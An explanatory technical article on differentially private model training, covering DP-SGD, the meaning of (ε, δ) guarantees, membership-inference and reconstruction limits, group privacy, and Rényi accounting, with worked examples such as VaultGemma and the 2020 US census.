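# Differential privacy in model training: what an (ε, δ) guarantee promises and how it is computed with Rényi accounting

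## How training is made differentially private

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the output of a computation over a dataset. Researchers in cryptography and databases developed it in the 2000s for statistical queries, such as the average length of stay in hospital records. In machine learning, the computation is a training run and the output is the trained model. Engineers limit what each record can contribute to the run, add random noise, and state the strength of the guarantee as two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), with smaller values meaning stronger privacy.

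### How a model gives away its training data

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its error on the training records, and the fit usually ends up a little better on those records than on others like them. An attacker can exploit the difference. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and tries to decide whether it was in the training data, which is sensitive in itself if the dataset is, say, a clinic's patient list. Against large language models this works, though not very well. For *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), researchers trained thousands of models with up to a billion parameters, and in practical training settings their attacks stayed below an AUC of 0.7. (AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outsider. A coin toss scores 0.5.)

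Extraction reveals more, because the attacker gets the text itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 1 13B, given the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, would continue it word for word about one time in seven (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

Some continuations are easy to guess, so a match alone is weak evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, with 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. Given 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of the training passages. It did so for only one of the newer passages, which turned out to have been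 in the training data. With 10-token continuations, the rate on training passages rose to 7.54%, but about a quarter of that was due to ordinary predictability.

Rates like these depend on the attack, and a better prompt may recover more. A low average also does not protect someone whose address is in the 0.74%. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, including attacks nobody has thought of, because it constrains the training procedure.

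### The definition, and why Gaussian noise needs a δ

The definition compares two runs, one with a given record and one without it. A *mechanism* is any randomized procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output; here it is a training run. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one record. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

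Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, for instance, no outcome becomes more than about 10.5% likelier because of one record.

This guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced it as ε-indistinguishability, for databases that differ in one entry. The definition uses a ratio of probabilities because a weaker measure of distance can be small even when a procedure reveals someone's data. Suppose a procedure picks one person at random from a database of n people and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record shifts the distribution of outputs by only 1/n in statistical distance, which is small for large n, even though every possible output exposes somebody. The ratio is infinite when the changed record is published, because the neighbouring database could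 not have produced that output.

A query can be made differentially private by adding noise in proportion to its *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the true answer. A count has sensitivity 1, so Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough. The density of this noise falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, so adding or removing one record changes the probability density of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε.

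Gaussian noise does not. Take a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. An answer that needs noise of x on one dataset needs noise of x + 1 on a neighbour whose count is one lower, and the ratio of the two densities is exp((2x + 1)/2s²). It grows without limit as x grows. With s = 1 the ratio is about 20 at x = 2.5 and about 245 at x = 5, so, as Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out, Gaussian noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy for any ε whatever. But large values of x are rare: noise above 2.5 comes up about 0.6% of the time, and noise above 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, dealt with the tail by adding a small allowance to the right-hand side:

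Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

They found the point where the ratio passes e^ε and let δ cover the probability beyond it.

Training uses Gaussian noise, even though it needs the extra parameter δ and Laplace noise does not, because a neural network's gradient has one coordinate for every weight. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates of the answer, while Gaussian noise must be scaled only to the length of the change as a vector. For an answer with a million coordinates, the sum can be 1,000 times the length.

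### One step of DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises the error fastest), and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adds noise inside the training loop rather than to the finished weights. For deep networks, it explains, there is in general no known tight bound on how far one record can move the final weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. According to the survey *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), Song and colleagues introduced this method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), in 2013 for linear classifiers, whose gradients have a natural bound. Bassily and colleagues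 sharpened the analysis in 2014 by taking the random choice of batches into account, and Abadi and colleagues later adapted the method to deep networks.

A single step, for a dataset of n records, goes as follows.

1. Form a batch by including each record independently with probability q, the *sampling rate*. This is Poisson sampling, and the batch size varies around qn.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the error on each record in the batch separately.
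3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ exceeds a fixed *clipping norm* C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the *noise multiplier*.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, qn.
7. Move the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate η sets.

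In one line, with θₜ for the weights at step t and the sum running over the batch:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η / qn) · ( Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ).

Clipping gives the sum a known sensitivity. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.5 stays the same, so adding or removing a record changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1. Each record's gradient must be clipped before summing. Ordinary training often clips the averaged gradient to keep learning stable, but that would not help here because a single record with an enormous gradient could still determine the average's direction.

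The privacy guarantee requires both clipping and noise. Without noise, an attacker who knew the batch and every other record in it could subtract those records' clipped gradients from the sum and recover the clipped gradient of the remaining record. Clipping is needed because a neural network's gradient has no fixed upper limit, so some record could otherwise produce a gradient large enough to stand out above any given level of noise. The standard deviation of the noise is set to σ times the clipping norm, which is the most any record can contribute to the sum. The privacy calculation therefore depends on σ but not on the clipping norm.

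For a similar reason, step 6 divides by the expected batch size, which is fixed. The actual size depends on whether the record in question was sampled, so dividing by it would mean that adding the record also rescaled every other record's contribution.

The weights depend on the data only through these noisy sums. Any further calculation on a differentially private output keeps the guarantee, a property called invariance to post-processing, so making the sums private is enough. The protection also holds against the attacker Abadi and colleagues consider, who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters, and controls some or even all of the other records.

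Clipping and noise reduce accuracy. For a network with a million weights and σ = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000C, while 500 clipped gradients can add up to at most 500C. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a fresh random direction at every step and partly averages out. Larger batches also help a great deal. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a billion parameters at Google, using an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.614. The noise in that case has a length of roughly 19,400C, while the clipped gradients can add up to about 518,000C.

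VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps and ended with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When the team prompted it with pieces of about a million training samples, they detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8, close to the 51.1 of GPT-2, an older model of similar size, and well below the 71.3 of the non-private Gemma 3 1B. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it scored 11.2 against Gemma 3's 39.8. Some gap on TriviaQA is perhaps to be expected, since differential privacy limits the influence of each record and so makes it hard to learn facts that appear in only a few.

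### The cost of a thousand steps

A guarantee for one step is of little use by itself, because a record can enter many batches and each one leaks a little more. As an example, a run uses n = 50,000 records, the size of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The sampling rate is q = 0.01, so the expected batch size is 500. The noise multiplier is σ = 1 and the run has T = 1,000 steps. Neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, and δ is 10⁻⁵, half of 1/n. Under Poisson sampling, the batch size has a standard deviation of about 22. A typical record enters about ten batches, though about two of the 50,000 will probably never enter any. The privacy calculation does not require the clipping norm, the learning rate, the size of the network or the data itself.

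The oldest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the losses from each step. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2006 that using an (ε, δ) mechanism T times is (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private, even if each use depends on the results of earlier ones. One step of the example run satisfies ε ≈ 0.84 at δ = 10⁻⁸, so a thousand steps satisfy ε ≈ 840 at the required δ = 10⁻⁵. The factor e^840 has 365 digits, which makes it useless as a limit on how much more likely one record can make an outcome.

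The sum is correct but far too pessimistic, because it treats every step as if it came out near the worst case. The *privacy loss* of a step is the logarithm of how much likelier the observed output is on one dataset than on its neighbour. This loss is random because the noise is random. At some steps the output is likelier on the dataset with the record, at others on the dataset without it, and much of this cancels. The later strong composition theorem accounts for the cancellation, and its total grows roughly with the square root of T for small ε. But it still starts from one (ε, δ) pair per step, which discards most of what is known about the shape of Gaussian noise.

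The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues computes, for each step, the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × privacy loss) for a range of values of λ, up to 32 in their implementation. For each λ, it adds these logarithms over the steps. After the last step, it converts the totals into an ε by bounding how often the accumulated loss can be large. This analysis gives a smaller ε than strong composition for the same algorithm and the same noise. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, strong composition gives ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. After 40,000 steps, the values are 24.22 and 2.55.

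In that paper the moments were an internal tool. Bun and Steinke (2016) reformulated concentrated differential privacy, a related notion due to Dwork and Rothblum, using the Rényi divergence. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, using the α-th moment of their likelihood ratio. Concentrated differential privacy requires a single linear bound in α to hold at all orders. Mironov (2017) dropped that requirement and defined Rényi differential privacy separately at each order, so an accountant can track a curve ρ(α) of any shape. Up to a factor of α − 1, this curve is what the moments accountant records with λ = α − 1, but it is now part of a privacy definition.

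The change matters because Rényi bounds of the same order add, while (ε, δ) pairs are awkward to combine. Gaussian noise satisfies a range of (ε, δ) pairs, and adding up steps in that form means picking one pair at each step, which loosens the bound a little each time. Murtagh and Vadhan showed that finding the best possible total for a series of differing mechanisms is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

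Four tasks remain for the example run. The first is to bound the Rényi divergence of a single noisy step at each order, with q = 0.01 and σ = 1. The second is to add up the bounds at each order over 1,000 steps, and the third is to convert the totals into the smallest ε they support at δ = 10⁻⁵. The fourth is to check whether a tighter accountant gives a lower ε, whether the code samples, clips and adds noise as the proof assumes, and whether an attack on the actual procedure finds more leakage than the stated ε allows.

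## Reading an (ε, δ) guarantee

Rényi accounting gives the example run ε = 2.11 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Since e^2.11 is about 8.25, the definition becomes

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ 8.25 · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + 0.00001

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible trained models.

Suppose the 50,000 records belong to the patients of a clinic, and one of them is Ann's. The set S can be any group of models that she might worry about, such as those that complete "Ann lives at" with her address, or those with an unusually low error on her record. The inequality covers all such sets, so nobody has to predict which kind of leak will matter. Because D and D′ can swap places, Ann's record can neither raise nor lower the probability of an outcome by much more than a factor of 8.25.

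Mironov explains the guarantee as a limit on how much contributing a record can raise the chance of a bad outcome. Suppose Ann fears some consequence of the training run that has a 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) chance of happening without her record. With her record, the chance is at most 0.83%. She may find a possible eightfold increase alarming or a 0.83% risk tolerable, but either way she can use the bound to decide whether to contribute.

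The probabilities come only from the randomness of training, which includes the choice of batches and the Gaussian noise. The definition makes no assumption about where the data came from. It holds for any individual and any dataset, however unusual the person's details (Harvard Privacy Tools Project, *Differential Privacy*), so an outlier gets the same protection as a typical patient. Because the probabilities come from training, ε is a property of the training procedure and not of the weights. A private run and an ordinary run could by chance produce identical weights, so nobody could find ε by inspecting them.

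### Adding, removing or replacing a record

Papers define "neighbouring" datasets in more than one way. Under the *add-or-remove* definition, which the example run uses, the datasets are identical except that one has an extra record. This definition suits cases where the secret is whether Ann was a patient. Under the *replace-one* definition, both datasets have the same size and differ in the content of one record, which suits cases where everyone knows Ann was a patient and the secret is her diagnosis.

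The same ε gives different guarantees under the two definitions, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. Ponomareva and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. Similarly, adding Ann's record changes a sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping norm C, but replacing it can change the sum by as much as 2C if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions.

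With the same noise, then, a run has a larger ε under replace-one than under add-or-remove. In the example run, replacing Ann's record amounts to removing it and then adding another, so the replace-one ε is at most 4.22, which is a factor of 68 instead of 8.25. If two models both have ε = 2.11, but one figure is for replace-one and the other is for add-or-remove, the replace-one model has the stronger guarantee, roughly twice as strong by Ponomareva and colleagues' rule of thumb. Some papers use a third version, zero-out, in which a blank record replaces the real one so that the dataset stays the same size. Its ε is comparable to an add-or-remove ε.

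### The limit on membership inference

An attacker who wants to know whether Ann's record was in the training data has to decide between two explanations of the model: it came from D, which contains the record, or from D′, which does not. Whatever the method, it amounts to a set S of models for which the attacker answers "member". The true positive rate, the chance of that answer when Ann is in the data, is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The false positive rate, the chance of the same answer when she is not, is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these names into the definition gives

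true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, derived this limit for pure differential privacy with replace-one neighbours. They stated it in terms of hypothesis testing, where the false positive rate is the level of a test and the true positive rate is its power.

There is another limit, which matters for attackers who answer "member" more freely. Swap D and D′ in the definition and take the models for which the attacker answers "not a member". The result, after rearranging, is

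true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate − δ).

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when no attacker can break either of the two limits on any pair of neighbouring datasets. For most purposes, this testing reading is easier to use than the original definition.

For ε = 2.11 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limits are as follows.

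| False positive rate | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.83% |
| 1% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 41.2% |
| 10.8% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 93.9% |

Under this guarantee, an attacker who wrongly accuses only 1% of non-members can catch at most about 8.2% of members. This limit is useful because an accusation means little if it is often false. At a false positive rate of 10.8%, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that catches 89.2% of members. The gap between these two rates, called the *membership advantage*, reaches its maximum of 0.784 at this point. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for this maximum, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

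The pair (ε, δ) alone gives no tighter limits on a test's error rates. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* that for every combination of error rates within the limits, (ε, δ) allows some pair of output distributions on which a test attains it. But a particular training run may be much harder to attack than these limits imply. DP-SGD satisfies a range of (ε, δ) pairs at once, and each pair rules out some attacks that the others allow.

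A single (ε, δ) pair can greatly understate the strength of a guarantee, as the 2020 US census shows. The Census Bureau published ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its redistricting data, a pair that allows a true positive rate of practically 100% at a false positive rate of 1%. The Bureau had converted this pair from a guarantee in terms of concentrated differential privacy. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that original guarantee. At a false positive rate of 1%, it limits an attacker as tightly as a pure ε of about 4.25 would, which caps the true positive rate at about 70%, a weak but real limit.

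### The limit on changing someone's mind

The guarantee can also be read in terms of belief. Suppose an attacker knows every record except Ann's and thinks there is some chance that hers is in the data. After seeing the model, the attacker should update by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this model with Ann's record / probability without it).

Under pure differential privacy, the fraction in brackets is at most e^ε, whatever model training produces. With ε = 2.11, a belief of 50% (even odds) can rise to odds of at most 8.25 to 1, or about 89%. A belief of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) can rise to at most about 7.7%. The odds can also fall by at most the same factor, which would lower a belief of 50% to about 11%.

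The example run has a δ above zero, so the fraction can exceed 8.25 for some models. The definition limits how often this happens. Take a threshold ε′ larger than ε, and let B be the set of models whose fraction exceeds e^ε′. These models are then at least e^ε′ times less likely without Ann's record than with it. Using B as the set S in the definition gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ δ / (1 − e^(ε − ε′)).

For ε′ = 4.22, the right-hand side is about 1.14 × 10⁻⁵. A run that includes Ann's record therefore has at most about a 1 in 88,000 chance of producing a model that moves the odds by more than a factor of 68, enough to take a belief from 50% to above 98.5%. The limit is weaker when ε′ is closer to ε. For ε′ = 2.21, the chance of moving the odds by more than a factor of 9.1 is at most about 1 in 9,500.

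### What δ allows

As the odds calculation shows, the chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε can be greater than δ, so the common description of an (ε, δ) guarantee as "ε-private except with probability δ" is misleading. For example, the Gaussian count from the first section, with noise of standard deviation 1, satisfies the definition with ε = 3 and δ ≈ 0.0015. Yet its privacy loss exceeds 3 whenever the noise is above 2.5, which happens in 0.62% of releases, about four times δ. The definition allows this because those outputs can also occur on the neighbouring dataset, and δ has to cover only the amount by which their probability exceeds e^ε times their probability on that dataset.

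For any two fixed neighbouring datasets, one can construct an ε-differentially private mechanism that agrees with the real one except with probability δ. Mironov's subtler objection is that this construction depends on the two datasets and generally cannot be extended to all datasets at once without weakening the guarantee exponentially.

The description also leaves out what happens in the remaining cases. Mironov distinguishes two possibilities, both compatible with the same ε and δ. Privacy may degrade gradually, with a somewhat larger ε holding in half of those cases, a still larger one in a quarter, and so on, so that Ann can always deny that her record was in the data. Or the mechanism may, with probability δ, reveal whether it was.

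A mechanism can satisfy the definition with ε = 0, the best possible value, and still publish people's records in full. One example does no training and only publishes records, each independently with probability δ. Removing Ann's record changes the output only if the mechanism would have published it, which happens with probability δ.

For n records, the mechanism exposes δn people on average. With n = 50,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is half a person per run, and the chance of exposing at least one person is 39%. At δ = 1/n, the average is one person and the chance is 63%. Ponomareva and colleagues give a similar worst-case argument for the usual advice that δ should be far smaller than 1/n. The example run's δ is half of 1/n, so it does not really follow that advice, although researchers often use 10⁻⁵ for datasets of this size. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the mechanism would expose someone in about one run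 in 2,000.

DP-SGD does not fail in this way. Gaussian noise can take any value, so every set of weights that is possible with Ann's record is also possible without it, and no model can prove that her record was used. Terada and colleagues note that a report omits this information when it gives only an (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero. The pair alone allows an attack with no false positives to succeed with probability δ, whereas under Gaussian noise such an attack can never succeed. A reader therefore cannot rule out sudden exposure from the two numbers alone, but can if the report also states that the noise was Gaussian.

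### Why later use of the model is safe

People query a trained model, compress it, fine-tune it on other data or use its answers to train a smaller model. None of this weakens the guarantee as long as the later steps do not use the private records again, because differential privacy is invariant to post-processing. The same property lets DP-SGD make only its sums private.

The proof is short. Let A be any procedure that takes the trained model and produces an outcome, such as an answer to a question, and let S be any set of outcomes. Assume for now that A involves no randomness. Let T be the set of all models for which the outcome falls in S. Then A produces an outcome in S exactly when the model is in T, so

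Pr[A(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[A(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The middle inequality is the original guarantee applied to T. If A uses randomness, as a chatbot does when it answers, the same argument applies to each possible result of its random choices. Averaging over these results preserves the inequality because the random choices do not depend on the private data.

This is why the definition had to cover every set of models. However complicated A is, some set T corresponds to the outcome Ann fears. The number of queries is also irrelevant, because the guarantee assumes the attacker already has the weights, and even a million queries can't reveal more about her record than the weights contain.

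A converse, due to Blackwell, also holds for a single pair of datasets, and Kairouz and colleagues use it in their proofs. If one mechanism's outputs never allow an attacker better error rates than another's, then some random procedure can imitate the first mechanism's outputs using only the second's. The attainable error rates therefore fully describe how well an attacker can tell the two datasets apart.

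### Guessing the record itself

An attacker may want to learn what a record contains, such as the diagnosis in Ann's file or the number plate in a photograph, rather than whether it was in the training data. The guarantee covers any use of the trained model, so it also limits how well the attacker can guess the content. The limit depends on how much the attacker knew beforehand.

Suppose the attacker knows every other record and has narrowed Ann's down to m equally likely candidates. Without the model, a guess is right with probability 1/m. With it, the attacker assigns each possible model to one candidate, which divides the models into m sets that do not overlap. If Ann's record is candidate i, the attack succeeds when the model falls in set i. By the definition, the probability of this is at most e^ε times the probability that training *without* Ann's record would produce a model in set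 i, plus δ. The m probabilities without her record add up to 1, because the model always falls in one of the sets. Averaging over the candidates gives

success rate ≤ e^ε/m + δ.

In the example run, an attacker with ten candidates succeeds at most 82.5% of the time. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) uses the example of a four-digit number plate, which has 10,000 candidates. With that many candidates, the limit for the example run is 0.083%. The same ε can offer little protection against an attacker choosing between a few possibilities and quite strong protection against one who has to find a long secret from scratch.

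*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version that does not require the candidates to be equally likely. If a membership attack's false positive rate is set to the attacker's best chance of guessing correctly without the model, the highest true positive rate it can reach is also a limit on the attacker's chance of guessing correctly with the model. The same limit applies to attempts to reconstruct a record, infer one attribute, or single out a person by a description that fits nobody else in the data.

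The rule is most useful with the full curve of error rates for the actual mechanism, because a single (ε, δ) pair can give a very loose answer. Hayes et al. computed the limit on an attacker's success directly for DP-SGD. They compared the noise an attacker would see without the target record to the noise plus the record's contribution in a random selection of steps, and estimated the best possible success rate by simulation. Their attacker has ten candidates and sees the noisy gradient from every step, which is more than the finished model reveals. In one experiment they fixed ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 100 steps, varied the sampling rate q, and adjusted the noise to keep ε the same. The limit on success rose from about 20% at q = 0.01 to about 35% at q = 0.99, while the success rate of their own attack rose from about 15% to about 32%.

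The pair (4, 10⁻⁵) alone would allow 98%. It also cannot be used to explain why one run is so much more exposed than the other, since both runs satisfy it. The runs differ elsewhere on the curve, and an attacker who starts with a 10% chance of being right is affected by a different part of it.

The choice of analysis also matters in practice. For the state-level data of the 2020 census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Kulynych and colleagues compared three upper bounds on how much the release could improve an attacker's success at inferring an attribute. A standard calculation from ε and δ gave more than 99 percentage points, an earlier method based on the Rényi divergence gave 73, and their own gave 52. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, limiting the increase in an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to 15 percentage points. With their analysis, meeting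 this limit took less noise than with the Rényi-based method, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

But they warn that whoever reports such a figure can make it look better by assuming an attacker who knows little. The limit of 0.083% for the number plate holds only if all 10,000 combinations are equally plausible. If a neighbour remembers three of the digits, ten candidates remain and the limit rises back to 82.5%.

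### When several records belong together

The guarantee limits the effect of one record. If Ann has two records in the data, someone comparing the runs with and without her has to apply it twice. Let D₀ contain both records, D₁ one of them and D₂ neither. Then

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ,

which comes to e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ. So ε doubles, from 2.11 to about 4.2, and δ grows from 10⁻⁵ to about 9 × 10⁻⁵. For a group of k records, the same chain gives

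ε becomes kε, and δ becomes δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

This property is called *group privacy*, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. For five records in the example run, ε is about 10.6 and δ is about 0.05. For six, δ is 0.43. For ten, ε is 21.1 and the formula gives a δ of about 2,000. Because a probability can never exceed 1, a δ of 1 or more sets no limit, so there is no guarantee for ten records.

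A very small δ keeps the formula meaningful for larger groups of records, though ε still grows. Ponomareva and colleagues consider users who each contribute up to 20 records to a run with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. Using a simpler and slightly looser formula, they get ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for a whole user. This δ looks small enough, but e^40 is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the guarantee has little practical value. Analyzing the training procedure with all of a user's records treated as one unit from the start will usually give a tighter guarantee than the general formula, which assumes the worst case for each record.

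Group privacy matters even when nobody appears in the data twice under their own name, because facts get copied. A phone number may be in an email, in three replies that quote it and in a web directory. If one of these documents is removed, a model can still learn the number from the others. VaultGemma's guarantee protects single sequences of text, and group privacy gives ε = 20 and a δ of about 0.008 for a secret that occurs in ten of them. Kulynych and colleagues note that, for models trained on the open internet, it is often infeasible to define the protected unit as a person, because one person's data can be scattered over many documents. Their bounds then measure the risk to a document.

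### What a model may still reveal about a person

Suppose the clinic's model shows that smokers with a certain blood marker often develop lung disease. An insurer who knows that Ann smokes and has the marker can now infer something about her risk of the disease, which may harm her. The inference would be just as good if she had never visited the clinic, because the other 49,999 records are enough to reveal the pattern. Differential privacy does not prevent such inferences, because preventing them would make it impossible to learn anything general from data about people.

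*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) contrasts differential privacy with an older approach, which compares what an attacker believes about a person before and after a release. By the older standard, a finding such as "smoking causes cancer" violates the privacy of every smoker. Differential privacy instead compares a release that uses the person's record with one that does not, and a general finding looks the same in both.

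The distinction is harder to apply when the records in a dataset resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Humphries and colleagues tested membership inference in that case. They trained a small neural network with differential privacy (δ = 10⁻⁵) on US census records from 1994 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They grouped similar records into two clusters, then drew 10,000 members from one and 10,000 non-members from the other, rather than dividing the data at random. They repeated the experiment 50 times. The attacks were ordinary ones that did not deliberately use the clusters, and some did little more than label a record a member when the model's error on it was low.

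The attacks came close to a perfect membership advantage when ε was 1 or more. For independent records, the advantage at ε = 1 is at most 0.46.

The guarantee still holds here. If the researchers had removed one record from the training set and retrained, the attack would almost certainly still have called that record a member, because the attack detects the cluster and the record belongs to the same cluster as the other 9,999. Going from one cluster to the other replaces all the records, so the only general limit comes from group privacy with k = n. It allows a factor of e^(nε), which is effectively no limit for 10,000 records. Still, if a cluster consists of one specialist clinic's patients, someone who learns that the model's training data came from that clinic, and that Ann fits the pattern, has learned something she may have wanted to keep secret.

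How often this matters in practice depends on the data. Splitting records by cluster is an extreme case, and Humphries and colleagues also tried natural divisions. When they trained on heart patients from one hospital and took the non-members from three others, the attacks did markedly better than on randomly mixed records. The absolute increase was smaller when they compared hospital stays in one region of Texas with those in the rest of the state. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Statistical Privacy Frameworks from the Perspective of Hypothesis Testing*, likewise found that the appropriate ε depends on both the attacker's prior knowledge and the correlation between records. The membership limits in the table above are therefore safe to use for judging whether leaving out a record would have made a difference. Using them to judge whether anyone can work out that Ann was included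 also requires that the other records give the attacker no information about whether she was.

### Data outside the private step

The guarantee covers only data that reaches the model through the clipped and noisy sums, but modern models use data in many other places. In one experiment, for example, Hayes and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. The resulting ε applies only to the CIFAR-10 images, so the ImageNet images, which shaped nearly all of the weights, have no protection.

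Steps outside the training loop can also leak private information, in smaller amounts that are easier to overlook. Developers build a language model's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, from the statistics of a body of text. If that text is the private data, the tokenizer leaks some information about it before training begins. Trying 30 learning rates on the private records and keeping the best one also leaks information, because the choice depends on those records. Ponomareva and colleagues list both steps among the parts of a training pipeline that need adjustment or separate accounting, because applying DP-SGD to the training loop alone does not make the whole procedure differentially private.

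The guarantee also does not protect the original records, which a thief could still copy from the clinic's database. Nor does it determine whether the clinic had permission to use Ann's record or how long the clinic may keep it.

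## Computing the Rényi curve of one training step

Rényi accounting uses the Rényi curve ρ(α) of each DP-SGD step, which bounds how far apart the step's output distributions can be with and without a given record. For the example run, with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, a short sum gives the curve at every whole-number order α. The curve is only 1.72 × 10⁻⁴ at α = 2, but it rises by a factor of about 21 between α = 9 and α = 10. The distribution of the privacy loss explains both the small values and the sharp rise.

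### The privacy loss as a random variable

Let P be the distribution of a mechanism's output on one dataset, and Q its distribution on a neighbouring dataset. Run the mechanism on the first dataset, observe the output Y, and compute

Z = ln( P(Y) / Q(Y) ).

This random quantity is the privacy loss (for continuous outputs, P(Y) and Q(Y) are densities). A negative value means that the output is evidence for the wrong dataset. Pure ε-differential privacy means that Z never exceeds ε.

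When the noise is Gaussian, the privacy loss is Gaussian too. Suppose the true answer is 1 with Ann's record and 0 without it, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then the loss is Z = (2Y − 1)/(2σ²), which is linear in the noisy output Y. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives its mean as 1/(2σ²) and its variance as 1/σ². With σ = 1, the loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and about 31% of outputs make the wrong dataset look more likely to an attacker.

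### What the order α controls

The Rényi divergence of order α is a rescaled logarithm of a moment of e^Z:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_P[ e^((α−1)Z) ] = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[ (P/Q)^α ].

E_P and E_Q are averages over outputs drawn from P and Q. The two forms agree because averaging a quantity over P is the same as multiplying it by P/Q and averaging over Q. A mechanism has the Rényi curve ρ(α) if D_α is at most ρ(α) for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in either order.

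The order α sets how much weight the average gives to bad outputs, and the divergence never falls as α rises. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the plain average of the loss, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At α = ∞ it is the largest possible loss, so a finite value there is pure differential privacy. In the blog post *Averaging risk*, Damien Desfontaines invents a mechanism whose worst outputs have a probability of 30% and multiply the attacker's odds by 150. The average loss corresponds to a factor of about 30. At order 2, the factor is the ordinary mean of the individual factors, 68.5, and at order 3 it is their quadratic mean, 90.4.

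A finite Rényi divergence at any order also rules out some mechanisms that an (ε, δ) guarantee can allow, such as one that publishes each record with probability δ. That mechanism has infinite divergence at every order because some outputs are possible with Ann's record and impossible without it.

Even one point on the curve limits how likely an outcome can become. Mironov derives the inequality

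Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ ( e^ρ(α) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] )^((α−1)/α).

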